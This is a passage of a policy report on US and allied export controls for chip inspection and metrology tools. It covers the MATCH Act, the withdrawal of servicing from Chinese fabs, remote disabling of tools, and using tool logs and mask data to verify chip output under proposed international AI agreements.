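The MATCH Act would deal with most of these leaks at once. Four senators from both parties introduced the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April 2026, alongside Baumgartner's bill in the House. Under the Senate text, the Commerce and State departments would have to work to a timetable that starts on the day the bill becomes law:

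- **Within 60 days**, they identify the equipment and the factories that the bill covers and send the list to Congress. They repeat this every year.
- **Within 90 days**, they brief Congress on their talks with allied supplier countries, including any incentives they could offer.
- **Within 150 days**, the Commerce Department imposes country-wide controls on covered equipment produced in the United States, and bans sales of all US-controlled goods to covered factories. The two departments also certify, for each ally, either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed.
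- **Within 240 days at the latest**, they certify the remaining allies, if they have used a one-time waiver of up to 90 days. The waiver requires evidence that the ally is taking concrete steps.

If the departments certify that diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must extend US controls to that ally's exports. It can control the tool directly, restrict the essential components inside it, or do both. It must also require licences for servicing equipment in covered factories, and refuse them. The text sets no deadline for this step, so an administration that dislikes the idea could delay. The Commerce Department may lift the controls once the ally adopts its own, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened them.

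A covered factory is any plant where a Chinese-owned company makes advanced-node chips. The term also includes every plant of SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and every Chinese maker of chip equipment, along with subsidiaries, affiliates and joint-venture partners. On paper, this closes the gap for new companies with new names, but officials would still have to find out who owns them.

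For equipment, the Senate text's test is whether China can make a comparable tool in sufficient volume. Volume is sufficient only if it could meet 75% of demand from all the countries of concern. A tool is comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside those countries would be as willing to buy it as the market leader's. KLA's wafer inspection tools would therefore stay on the list if a Chinese alternative met only half of China's demand, however good it was, or if Samsung or TSMC would not consider buying it.

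The bill names immersion DUV scanners, cryogenic etching machines, cobalt deposition machines, and the deposition and etching tools for the vertical connections in stacked memory, but not inspection or metrology tools. It also covers components without listing any. It covers inspection tools through their export control classification numbers. The Senate text includes everything in 3B993 unless officials find that a particular item fails the test, so sensitive wafer inspection and overlay tools would go from an entity-based control to a country-wide one. EUV mask inspection tools qualify because they already need a licence for all of China.

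The text is unclear about the remaining tools. It also includes any equipment that needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". These countries include Iran and North Korea, and even the tools in 3B992 need a licence to go there. A literal reading would therefore put every CD-SEM and chip tester under country-wide control, but the drafters probably meant equipment that already needs a licence for every buyer in China.

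The House text of June 2026 is much narrower on this point, because its automatic list leaves out the inspection part of 3B993. The only inspection tools for chipmaking on that list are the EUV mask tools. The bill would cover KLA's wafer inspection tools only if officials decided that China makes nothing comparable in high volume. This difference between the two texts probably matters more for the use of inspection tools as a lever than anything else in the bill.

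The Senate text's 150-day deadline applies to covered equipment "produced in the United States", but KLA's largest manufacturing site is in Singapore. Tools made there would instead come under the provisions for allied supplier countries, so Singapore would have to agree to controls or have them imposed. Sales to covered factories would stop either way.

The country-wide controls have one general exception, for existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix have large plants there.

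#### Whether it passes this year

The bill's supporters attached it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In July 2026 it went into a package of amendments with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China for 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their chips abroad (Senator Banks's office, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

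On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. But five days later IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad. He said it might miss the defence bill and wait until 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time, though he still expected enough support for tighter controls of some kind. As of that report, the MATCH Act was neither law nor formally postponed.

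### Allied and industry objections

The Dutch government objects that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export to China. Prime Minister Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, have promised to do "everything in their power" to get the proposal scrapped, and Sjoerdsma arranged two days of talks in Washington for the week of 8 December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, not impose them on one another.

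Toolmakers also stand to lose revenue from restrictions. IO+ puts China's share of ASML's net revenue at about one-fifth, while Manufacturing Dive puts it at about 30% for 2025. Among Japanese firms, Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales. In inspection, Hitachi High-Tech has more to lose than Lasertec, because Japan already controls exports of Lasertec's EUV tools.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies lithography companies as the bill's main targets. Inspection tools are a side issue in this dispute, although the same provisions would cover them. That could make a narrower agreement on inspection tools easier to reach. Japan would have to add perhaps two or three items to its export control list, and the Netherlands has already added some. The tools' minor role could also mean that nobody tries to negotiate such an agreement.

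Companies have made a different argument since the first rules. Many commenters on the October 2022 controls said that unilateral restrictions would hurt American toolmakers and fail anyway, because foreign companies would design American parts out of their products or sell what the Americans couldn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had narrowed the controls to reduce this risk, and that some threats were too urgent to wait for a multilateral agreement. Technology companies have lobbied against all three bills attached to the defence bill. It is harder to judge how far controls also speed up the development of Chinese substitutes.

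The MATCH Act's sponsors accept much of the argument about unilateral controls but draw the opposite conclusion, that if American companies lose sales to Japanese and Dutch ones, the Japanese and Dutch should be bound too. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Ricketts calls the present system a patchwork that Beijing "easily bypasses using front companies" and complains that US restrictions are stronger than those of its allies. Senator Kim stresses diplomacy, and the Senate text describes a negotiated agreement with positive incentives as the best and most sustainable way to align controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* also gives fairness as a motive for the bill, but predicts that the limits on servicing will have the largest effect.

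The fairness argument addresses only part of the companies' complaint. KLA would probably welcome a rule that stopped Hitachi High-Tech from selling to SMIC, but the Senate text would also stop KLA from selling its most sensitive tools to Chinese factories that make older chips. These sales are a large part of the $4 billion a year, and equal treatment wouldn't replace that revenue. The argument also doesn't satisfy the Dutch, who object to American control over their exports even when it treats everyone alike.

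#### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States has tried similar sales restrictions before. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. European companies held most of the contracts, and several were building gas turbines with technology from General Electric. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence.

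The allies refused to comply. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and the British government used a law against foreign interference in trade to order companies there to do the same. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of another American company to fulfil a Soviet-bound contract, and rejected the American ban as a defence. The United States cut off several of the companies from American goods and technology. In November, after five months, Reagan lifted the ban in return for promises to study a common policy on trade with the Soviet Union, and the pipeline was built.

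The dispute is evidence that allies can defeat a control imposed on their own companies, even when the technology really is American. The United States has more power to force compliance now than it did in 1982. European governments then wanted the gas, so the ban threatened their energy supply as well as their exports. Chipmaking tools also depend on American parts and technology much more continuously than a turbine did, and a company such as ASML would find it hard to operate without them for five months. But the Dutch response to the MATCH Act uses the same argument about sovereignty, and a government under enough pressure could again order its companies to deliver.

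### Chinese retaliation

China has answered several rounds of controls by restricting exports of minerals whose supply it dominates, much as the United States and its allies dominate chip tools. It began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, shortly after Japan's rules took effect. Gallium is used in some chips and lasers, and germanium in infrared lenses. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its new rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) treats the American rules and the Chinese bans as a single exchange.

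Rare earths gave China more leverage. They are essential to the strong magnets in electric motors, including the motors that position wafers in inspection tools. In October 2025 China announced broad new licensing rules for rare earths. The rules also covered some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, an approach modeled on the American foreign direct product rule.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a rule that would have closed the main gap in the Entity List by treating any company at least half-owned by listed companies as listed. In November, as part of a trade truce that also covered tariffs, the United States suspended this rule for a year and China suspended its October rules for the same period. Because the truce covered so much, it's hard to say how much China's mineral controls alone achieved. But the United States did suspend a control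 on Chinese chipmakers' affiliates within weeks of adopting it. The MATCH Act would write a broader version of that control into law.

Beijing objected in July, when the three bills were added to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Controls on inspection tools would be a small part of whatever China chose to retaliate against, so a government can't assume that modest controls on these tools will bring only a modest response.

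## Withdrawing service, parts and software

A ban on new sales leaves a factory with every tool it already owns. Chinese factories own many of these tools. KLA alone earned about $8 billion from Chinese customers in the two years to June 2025. To reduce the output of the tools already installed, and not just slow the growth in their number, a government has to disrupt what keeps them working, such as service, parts and software.

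### What a tool needs after delivery

Every measuring tool drifts as its parts age. To correct the drift, the factory measures something of known size. For a line-width tool this is a wafer with lines whose spacing a standards laboratory has certified, and for a particle detector it is a wafer carrying plastic spheres of known diameter. Factories usually run a reference wafer every day or every shift, and take the tool out of use if the result has changed. They also have to keep tools of the same type in agreement, because if two electron microscopes differ by half a nanometre, engineers may spend a week looking for a process fault that doesn't exist.

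Some parts wear out on a schedule. The glass bulb of the plasma lamp in an optical inspection tool slowly darkens under the lamp's ultraviolet light. In tools that use ultraviolet lasers, the beam gradually damages the crystals that shorten its wavelength. The electron source in most line-width microscopes is a heated tungsten tip that typically lasts a year or two of continuous running. Robots, vacuum pumps and moving stages wear out too, but they are more like the parts in other machines.

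Software updates fix errors and add better methods of telling real defects from noise. Each layer of each new product also needs its own recipe, meaning the tool's settings. Factory engineers write many recipes and ask the toolmaker's specialists for help with the hard ones. Large factories often have the toolmaker's engineers on site permanently.

Toolmakers rarely publish maintenance schedules, but KLA's accounts give a rough idea of how much servicing its tools get. Service brought in $820 million of KLA's $3.66 billion revenue in the June 2026 quarter, or 22%, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The share was about the same two years earlier. Quartr also reports more than 57,000 installed KLA tools, so the average tool brings in about $58,000 a year in service revenue. That would pay for regular visits and some parts, but not for a full-time engineer. The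 amount varies widely between tools, because many are old and simple, and the newest must cost far more to maintain.

KLA's tools have a median lifetime of 24 years, and over that time customers pay more for service than they paid for the tool. The analyst Sravan Kundojjala, whose post AI Gossip (2026) republished, says that tools KLA sold in 1995 still bring in $100 million a year. Most customers sign a service contract after a 12-month warranty, and more than 80% of service revenue comes from multi-year contracts. These figures show how long a tool can last with KLA's help, and the best evidence about tools without it comes from China since October 2022.

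### The withdrawal of October 2022

The US rules of 7 October 2022 restricted people as well as goods. They required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced-node chips in China. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under American law, or anyone in the United States. Support included servicing a machine, even one with no American parts.

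Within days, KLA's legal department emailed staff in China to end sales and service to advanced factories at 11:59 pm on 11 October, the night before the restriction on US persons took effect, according to an unnamed source in the Taipei Times. The email covered advanced logic, DRAM (a computer's working memory) at 18 nm and below, and NAND (flash memory, which keeps data without power) with 128 or more stacked layers. KLA also stopped supplying the Chinese plants of Intel and SK Hynix. Someone at another toolmaker told reporters that "we are all overreacting at first" while lawyers worked out the details.

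The Wall Street Journal reported that week that KLA and Lam Research had withdrawn their staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest NAND maker. They had also paused support for installed equipment and stopped installing new tools. SK Hynix soon received a one-year authorisation for its Chinese plants. YMTC did not, and in December the United States added it to the Entity List. McGuire says the rule led every American toolmaker to end maintenance at advanced Chinese factories, both on site and remotely.

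Companies from allied countries mostly kept servicing their tools. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* explains that the foreign direct product rule covers goods but doesn't explicitly cover service after a sale. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allied engineers were still working at SMIC and Huawei plants. Hitachi High-Tech could therefore keep maintaining its line-width microscopes, and ASML its overlay tools, while KLA's optical inspection tools lost official support. KLA's tools would be the hardest for China to replace, so the withdrawal was a fairly demanding test of how well factories cope without that support.

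### What happened to YMTC

YMTC has become the world's third-largest NAND supplier by volume, though many people expected it to collapse. In December 2022 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that it might leave the market for modern NAND by 2024. *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (권, 2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint put YMTC's share of NAND shipments at 16.5% in the second quarter of 2026. An earlier report of Counterpoint's figures, *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026), gave 14%, but YMTC ranked third in both. *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company wants to be first by the end of 2027.

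YMTC's recovery was smaller than its revenue suggests. Its parent company took in 47 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, about three times its average quarter in 2025. But YMTC's average price had risen by 173%, so most of the increase came from the worldwide memory shortage. Adjusting for the price increase suggests that YMTC shipped only about 9% more than in an average quarter of 2025. 황 also reports that its production lines were practically at full capacity.

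YMTC kept its factories full but fell behind in technology. In late 2022 it was selling 232-layer NAND, level with the best in the world. It has since reached 267 layers, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026), while SK Hynix began mass production at 321 layers in 2024. YMTC makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds them together, which has let it add layers with equipment it already had.

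It is hard to say how much of this is due to YMTC managing without KLA's engineers. The company still had access to foreign equipment. McGuire cites a congressional finding that it was among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker in 2022–2024, though some of those purchases must date from before the cut-off. He also says YMTC uses a network of subsidiaries to obtain restricted equipment. NAND also tolerates defects better than processors do, because the chip's controller corrects errors and replaces bad blocks with spare ones.

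SMIC is a better test for AI chips. KLA's email covered advanced logic as well, so SMIC's 7 nm lines should have lost KLA's support on the same night. SMIC has since expanded those lines and introduced N+3, which rules out a rapid collapse. Its yields are poor, but its shortage of other equipment also affects them, so they don't isolate the effect of losing service.

The American rule applied only to certain factories, though, and KLA continued to service Chinese factories that make older chips. China therefore kept engineers with current KLA training and a legal supply of spare parts, some of which may have ended up at restricted factories. Ending KLA service across China would remove both, so the record since 2022 probably understates the effect of such a ban.

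### How quickly unsupported tools would decline

The case for cutting off service is that it would work faster than a sales ban. Inspection tools have a median life of 24 years, so a factory could keep using its existing tools long after a sales ban, which would mainly prevent expansion. Ending service would start to reduce the number of working tools almost at once. McGuire thinks that restricting allied servicing would probably degrade China's existing advanced production, and that without such a restriction China might keep its 7 nm capacity for the foreseeable future. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) recommends restricting ASML's servicing of China's existing immersion scanners, the most advanced kind of DUV scanner. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect ASML's and Tokyo Electron's tools to be inoperable within a year of losing support.

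That one-year estimate is for scanners, etching machines and deposition machines, and probably doesn't apply to inspection tools. The plasma in an etching machine erodes the chamber around it, so the factory replaces chamber parts constantly. A scanner's laser needs fresh gas and occasionally new components. Most inspection tools only shine light on a wafer or scan it with electrons. In an earlier post republished by AI Gossip (2025), Kundojjala describes KLA's service business as less dependent on consumable parts than Lam's. SMIC and YMTC have also gone four years without official support for their KLA tools, and both still make chips.

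A broken inspection tool also does less immediate harm than a broken scanner, which holds up the wafers behind it. When an inspection tool stops, the factory checks fewer lots and takes more risk.

Some of the argument about lithography also applies to inspection tools, which need specialists to align their optics, lasers that few companies make, and software that only the toolmaker can change. Inspection tools can also appear to work when they are failing, which scanners rarely do. A weak lamp makes the image noisier, so engineers raise the detection threshold, and the tool then misses more defects. Engineers can find the loss by scanning a reference wafer with known defects. They can then scan more slowly to collect the missing light, but if the lamp has lost half its brightness, the tool has to run at half speed.

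These effects would probably build up over several years. Shortages of spare lamps or electron sources would cause problems first, perhaps within one to three years once stocks ran out. The optics would last much longer.

### Rehired engineers, copied parts and stripped tools

Sceptics reply that China could do the servicing itself. ChinaTalk points out that the ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers who work in Chinese factories are mostly Chinese, hired locally, and would not leave the country with their employers. Factories could hire them at higher salaries. Unauthorised companies already sell copies of many parts, and the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser could perhaps supply light sources for scanners. A factory could use parts from some of its tools to repair others.

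Rehiring should work well for routine maintenance of inspection tools, assuming KLA also hires locally. An experienced engineer can replace a lamp, realign a stage or run a calibration without KLA's help. Unusual faults are harder to fix because KLA's designers have the drawings and source code. An engineer who left KLA in 2022 knows the tools of that year, which are the ones a restricted factory owns, but not later improvements.

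Copied parts are less useful for keeping inspection tools running than for etching tools. An inspection tool's pumps, robots and computers are easy to replace, but its lenses, mirrors and image sensors are not. Quartr's summary of KLA's investor day lists custom optics and proprietary hardware among the company's main advantages. Etching machines use up the same few parts again and again, so a company that copies them has a steady market, whereas a replacement lens for an inspection tool might sell only a handful of times in a decade. This matters less to the factory because lenses rarely need replacing.

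Stripping some tools for spares can keep many more of a factory's tools running after its supply of parts ends. For example, a factory might have 40 inspection tools, each made of ten modules, and each module might have a 10% chance per year of failing beyond repair. Without spares, a tool survives the year only if all ten modules do, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. About 14 tools would still work after one year and two after three. If engineers can move working modules between tools, the scarcest kind of module limits how many tools can run. About 36 modules of each kind would still work after one year and 29 after three, so the factory could keep roughly that many tools running.

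Moving parts between tools does not help if the parts wear out at a predictable age, such as lamps that all last a year, and no one can supply replacements. The light sources are therefore the parts to watch, and the ones a Chinese laser company would have most reason to copy. Its copy would only need to be bright enough to keep an old tool useful, which is easier than matching KLA's newest source.

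The sceptics' case is weakest on software, but only for a factory that wants to change its products or processes. The installed version will run for as long as the tool's computer does, and engineers can keep using existing recipes for existing products. They can also write new recipes, with less help and more trial and error. When a new process introduces a structure that the software has no model for, a film-measurement tool may give a poor measurement or none. Chinese programmers could write replacement software if the tool exports its raw data, but they would need to do so for each type of tool. Like a sales ban, ending software support would mostly delay the next process.

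#### What the supplier loses by leaving

In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a lithography engineer with 30 years in the industry, argues that ending ASML's service in China would be a disaster for the United States. He estimates that about 350 immersion scanners operate there. If ASML stopped servicing them, he argues, Chinese toolmakers would be free to maintain them, take them apart and collect machine data that even the factories can't see today, and could then use the data to develop their own scanners. *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that continued servicing by American and allied companies is speeding up China's work on its own scanners.

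Both could be partly right about scanners, since visiting engineers spread skills and an abandoned machine is easier to copy. For inspection tools, the copying risk has already arisen at the factories KLA left in 2022, where no one has a service contract to lose by opening the machine. Extending the withdrawal to the whole country would expose many more tools to copying, including newer ones that KLA has sold to factories making older chips. KLA would also lose its engineers' regular visits, which help it catch diverted tools.

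### Legal refusal and remote disabling

Governments have so far relied on legal restrictions, which need no special hardware, apply to tools of any age, and can be reversed with a licence. But the restrictions have to cover everyone who could service the tools. McGuire proposes to cover allied companies through General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule against dealing in goods obtained in violation of export controls. Officials would issue guidance that any advanced Chinese factory on the Entity List probably has such goods. Anyone, including a Japanese or Dutch engineer, would then need a licence to service equipment there. The MATCH Act would have a similar effect through legislation.

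A toolmaker could in principle go further and switch its machines off. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. pq-cybarg's *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, an anonymous web page, describes the method as a maintenance update and marks the report as contested and unconfirmed. There seems to be no public evidence that KLA, Lasertec, Hitachi High-Tech or any other inspection toolmaker can do the same.

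KLA sells some of its software for limited periods. According to KLA's *Annual report* (2026), its term licences differ from its perpetual ones only in how long the customer may use the software. If the software enforces the end date, KLA could disable it by declining to renew. But the report doesn't link term licences to the programs that run the tools, and they may apply mainly to separate programs for analysing the data.

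Remote disabling would be much faster than refusing service, and it would affect every connected tool at once, leaving factories no time to train engineers or copy parts. It would probably work only once, because chip factories already guard their networks closely and any factory that expected a shutdown command would disconnect its tools. A more robust design would make the tool stop unless it regularly received a new code from the toolmaker. The owner would have physical access to the machine and plenty of time, and could still try to break the code.

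Customers elsewhere would object too, because TSMC or Samsung would have to accept that a foreign government or a hacker might stop their production lines. McGuire similarly warns that Chinese equipment in an American factory could be used to disrupt it. A toolmaker would also have to build the mechanism in before delivery. KLA can't add it to the tools at SMIC's advanced lines, because its engineers aren't allowed to work on them.

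## Using the tools to verify chip production

If two rival governments agreed to limit how many AI chips they make, each would want to check the other's factories. Inspection and metrology tools look like a reasonable place to start, because they record what passes through them and because factories in both countries own many of the same models. But proposals for AI agreements have mostly focused on other machines. One lists inspection tools among the equipment to track, but none seems to suggest using the data they collect.

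### What proposed agreements ask of chip factories

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under Article VI, an international technical body would monitor AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre. The monitoring would cover logic chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that the body couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips until the body could track it.

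The treaty's council could also cap yearly output, so that no country could build up spare capacity and then leave. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but every sale of AI chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, because AI chips last a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many more.

The notes to the draft treaty suggest starting with memory, logic chips, the later steps, and key inputs such as EUV scanners. They don't mention inspection or metrology tools, though the phrase "AI chip manufacturing equipment" could include them. The treaty leaves the definitions and the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

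Other proposals overlap with this one but emphasise different checks:

- Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose site inspections to find out how many chips a factory makes and of what kind. Inspectors could set an upper limit on output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines. They could also pull chips partway through production to check for required security features. The only machines the proposal names are lithography scanners.
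- Scher and Thiergart add a registry of factories, custody records for components, tracking of EUV machines, cameras, interviews with staff, and a comparison of randomly chosen chips with the approved design.
- *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches an agreement in which states declare their advanced AI chips and "the machines that make them". That wording may or may not cover machines that only inspect.
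- Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is concerned with which chips a factory makes, in case an agreement bans research into better ones. Chip factories see their customers' designs, and an independent laboratory can take a finished chip apart to learn how well it performs. He also suggests that the companies selling chip design software could refuse to serve forbidden projects. He doesn't mention inspection tools for this purpose.

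The exception is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes that an international body keep a register of critical equipment, including inspection and metrology tools, track this equipment with tags and custody records, and audit suppliers and factories. The paper also proposes production quotas for chipmakers, similar to the US government's quotas for controlled drugs. Factories would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with output and shipping records. The scheme would track where inspection tools are, but the paper doesn't discuss what the tools' logs could add to the audit.

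*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include tracking of chip production, three include factory inspections, and only two include output caps or controls on factory equipment. The inspection count is a little low, since *Toward a Global Regime* also calls for site visits. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden factories are not a pressing problem yet, because a factory that makes frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret. If better algorithms let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips, a smaller hidden factory would be enough, and tracking chipmaking equipment would help more. This is probably the best argument in these papers for keeping a register of inspection tools, although *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't single out those tools.

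The proposals differ on how ready factory inspections are. Scher and Thiergart rated their feasibility as high and thought they could start within a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which Scher co-wrote a few months later, rated them as needing significant effort. The later rating seems more realistic for a cap on output, because inspectors would have to count chips as well as tour the factory. The same paper describes a complete shutdown as much easier to verify, since satellite images and electricity use can show that a factory has stopped.

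### Finding factories through sales records

Toolmakers know who bought each machine, where their engineers installed it, and who pays for its service. Their governments can ask for these records without the buyer's consent, so this is the only use of the tools that needs no treaty. The congressional finding that YMTC was among the top thirty customers of every major toolmaker illustrates what sales data can show.

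A large order for sensitive wafer inspection tools from a company that claims to make only older chips would be a warning sign, but not proof, because the same tools are useful in older production. SiEn and Pensun told their American suppliers that the tools were for older production, and the suppliers delivered. Sales records can show that a factory exists and what it could make, but anyone relying on them has only the buyer's word for what it actually makes.

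They also give only a loose limit on output, because a factory can process more wafers with the same inspection tools by inspecting fewer lots.

A count of scanners gives a much firmer limit on a factory's output than a count of inspection tools, because a factory can't skip an exposure. Suppose a scanner can make 150,000 whole-wafer exposures a month and each finished wafer needs 50 of them. One scanner can then support at most 3,000 finished wafers a month, and ten scanners 30,000. Wasil and colleagues were right to choose scanners for this purpose. Sales of inspection tools are more useful for noticing a factory than for measuring its output.

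### Counting wafers from tool logs

An inspection tool keeps a log of its scans. No proposal suggests estimating output from these logs, so the method here is inference from how factories use the tools. The basic formula is simple:

wafers ≈ scans / (share of wafers sampled × number of steps inspected)

Suppose the logs show 40,000 scans in a month, and the factory inspects wafers at 20 steps. If it samples 20% of its wafers, it made 40,000 / (0.2 × 20) = 10,000 wafers. If it samples 5%, it made 40,000. These figures are illustrative, but a fourfold gap is realistic because factories change their sampling rates by large amounts as a process matures.

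If a factory doubled its output and halved its sampling rate, the number of scans would stay the same. It might do this for ordinary business reasons. If its inspection tools already run day and night, the number of scans mostly reflects how many tools it owns.

Smaller errors matter too. If an inspector knew the sampling rate to within a fifth and the number of steps to within a tenth, the estimate for the 20% case would range from about 7,600 to 13,900 wafers. At 29 good AI chips per wafer, the best case in the earlier yield illustration, the 3,900 wafers between 10,000 and 13,900 would hold about 113,000 chips. A fairly well-informed inspector could therefore miss nearly as many chips as Huawei is expected to make in an average month of 2026, which is 125,000.

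Logs also contain scans unrelated to output. Engineers rescan wafers after changing a recipe, run reference wafers to check the tool, and inspect experimental wafers that the fab will never sell.

Several other records would narrow the estimate. The most useful is the factory's sampling plan, the rules that decide which lots go to which inspections, together with evidence that the factory followed it. Records of blank wafer purchases also limit the total, because a factory can't process wafers it never had. If the factory in the example received only 15,000 blank wafers that month and had few in stock, the estimate of 40,000 is impossible.

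Lot numbers might help even more. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. The same arithmetic works for wafers if the factory numbers its lots in order and the sample is roughly random. If an inspector sees k different lots and the highest number is m, the estimated total is

N = m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

Suppose the factory in the example inspects whole lots of 25 wafers. The 40,000 scans then come from 80 lots in both cases. If the highest lot number in the log is 396, the estimate is 400 lots, or 10,000 wafers. If it is 1,580, the estimate is about 1,600 lots, or 40,000 wafers. This calculation doesn't require knowing the sampling rate. But a factory can defeat it by numbering lots out of order, and some may already do so to hide their output from customers and rivals.

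An inspector can't work out the number of AI chips from an exact wafer count alone. The factory may make phone processors on the same line, and the inspector would also need to know the yield, the share of chips that work. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 wafers hold 290,000 good AI chips at a defect density of 0.1 per cm² and 60,000 at 0.3. Inspection data could help, because engineers use it to estimate defect density, but electrical test records would be better, since they cover practically every chip.

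### Recognising a design from its masks

Mask inspection could show which chip a factory is making, because the masks carry the design. When a mask holds a single large chip, the tool's computer also holds the design file for that layer, which serves as the reference for die-to-database inspection.

AI chips are fairly easy to recognise. The draft treaty mentions their large HBM capacity and their specialised units for multiplying matrices. An inspector would expect the masks to show a very large chip with big blocks of identical circuits and many memory connections along its edges. Scher proposes learning similar facts from the factory's design files or from finished chips. Using the mask inspection tool for this is again this report's inference, but it would allow a check before the factory had made any chips.

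Verification could also be more discreet if inspectors approved a design once, locked the file, and had the tool report only whether each new mask matches it. Mask inspection already makes this comparison to find defects. The main change would be that inspectors, not the factory, control the file and receive the result.

The pattern on a mask differs from the designer's drawing because mask shops distort the shapes so that they print correctly on the wafer. The inspectors would have to approve the distorted version or repeat the calculation that produced it. They would also have to approve a new version whenever the factory improved the mask, which can happen several times in a product's life.

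Inspectors can learn almost nothing about quantity from mask data, because a factory could use a set of masks for ten wafers or for thousands. It could also have a second set made at another mask shop and never put it through the monitored tool. There are only eight EUV mask shops in the world, so inspectors could perhaps watch them all, but a DUV factory probably has more shops to choose from. The scanner's log is better for connecting design and quantity, because the scanner loads a particular mask before each exposure.

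### How a factory could defeat the checks

The factory keeps the logs to help its own engineers. It owns the tools and the computers that hold the logs, so it could delete entries, disconnect a tool or stop recording. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as a way to defeat inspections of data centres, and the same problem applies to chip factories.

Spot checks are the usual defence against doctored records. An inspector picks lots at random on the factory floor and looks each one up in the factory's records. If the factory has left 10% of its lots out, the chance of catching at least one omission in 30 checks is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But spot checks work only with a record that should include every lot, such as a scanner's log. Most lots never go through a given inspection, so a lot that is missing from an inspection log isn't suspicious. This seems to be the most serious weakness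 of inspection logs as evidence, and better security on the tool wouldn't fix it.

A factory could also bypass the monitored tools by sending declared lots through its KLA machines and undeclared lots through Chinese machines, older machines that inspectors don't know about, or no inspection. Wasil and colleagues name concealed manufacturing capacity as the main way to evade factory inspections. Inspection tools are also much easier to move than scanners. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reports ASML's argument that an EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so it could hardly be moved or run without the company knowing. A typical inspection tool weighs a small fraction of that, and KLA has tens of thousands in the field.

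Chipmakers would object to exposing their trade secrets. Defect maps reveal yields, which SMIC keeps secret and TSMC wouldn't want its rivals to see. Mask data belongs partly to customers such as Nvidia and Huawei. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting inspectors to what they need, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country, under strict security, could examine chip designs. These safeguards should work fairly well for counting, which needs lot numbers and times but no images. Checking masks is harder because inspectors would have to see the secret designs themselves.

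The toolmakers would probably resist as well. In November 2025 a Dutch book about ASML set off "an unprecedented wave of scrutiny", according to Digitimes' *ASML hit by explosive spy allegations, testing limits of semiconductor neutrality*. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) rejects as "factually incorrect" any suggestion that the company had offered to act on a government's behalf. The statement shows how damaging ASML considered the suspicion, though nobody had asked the company to help an international inspectorate. A Chinese factory that thought KLA's engineers were reporting to Washington would keep them away from anything sensitive, or stop buying from KLA.

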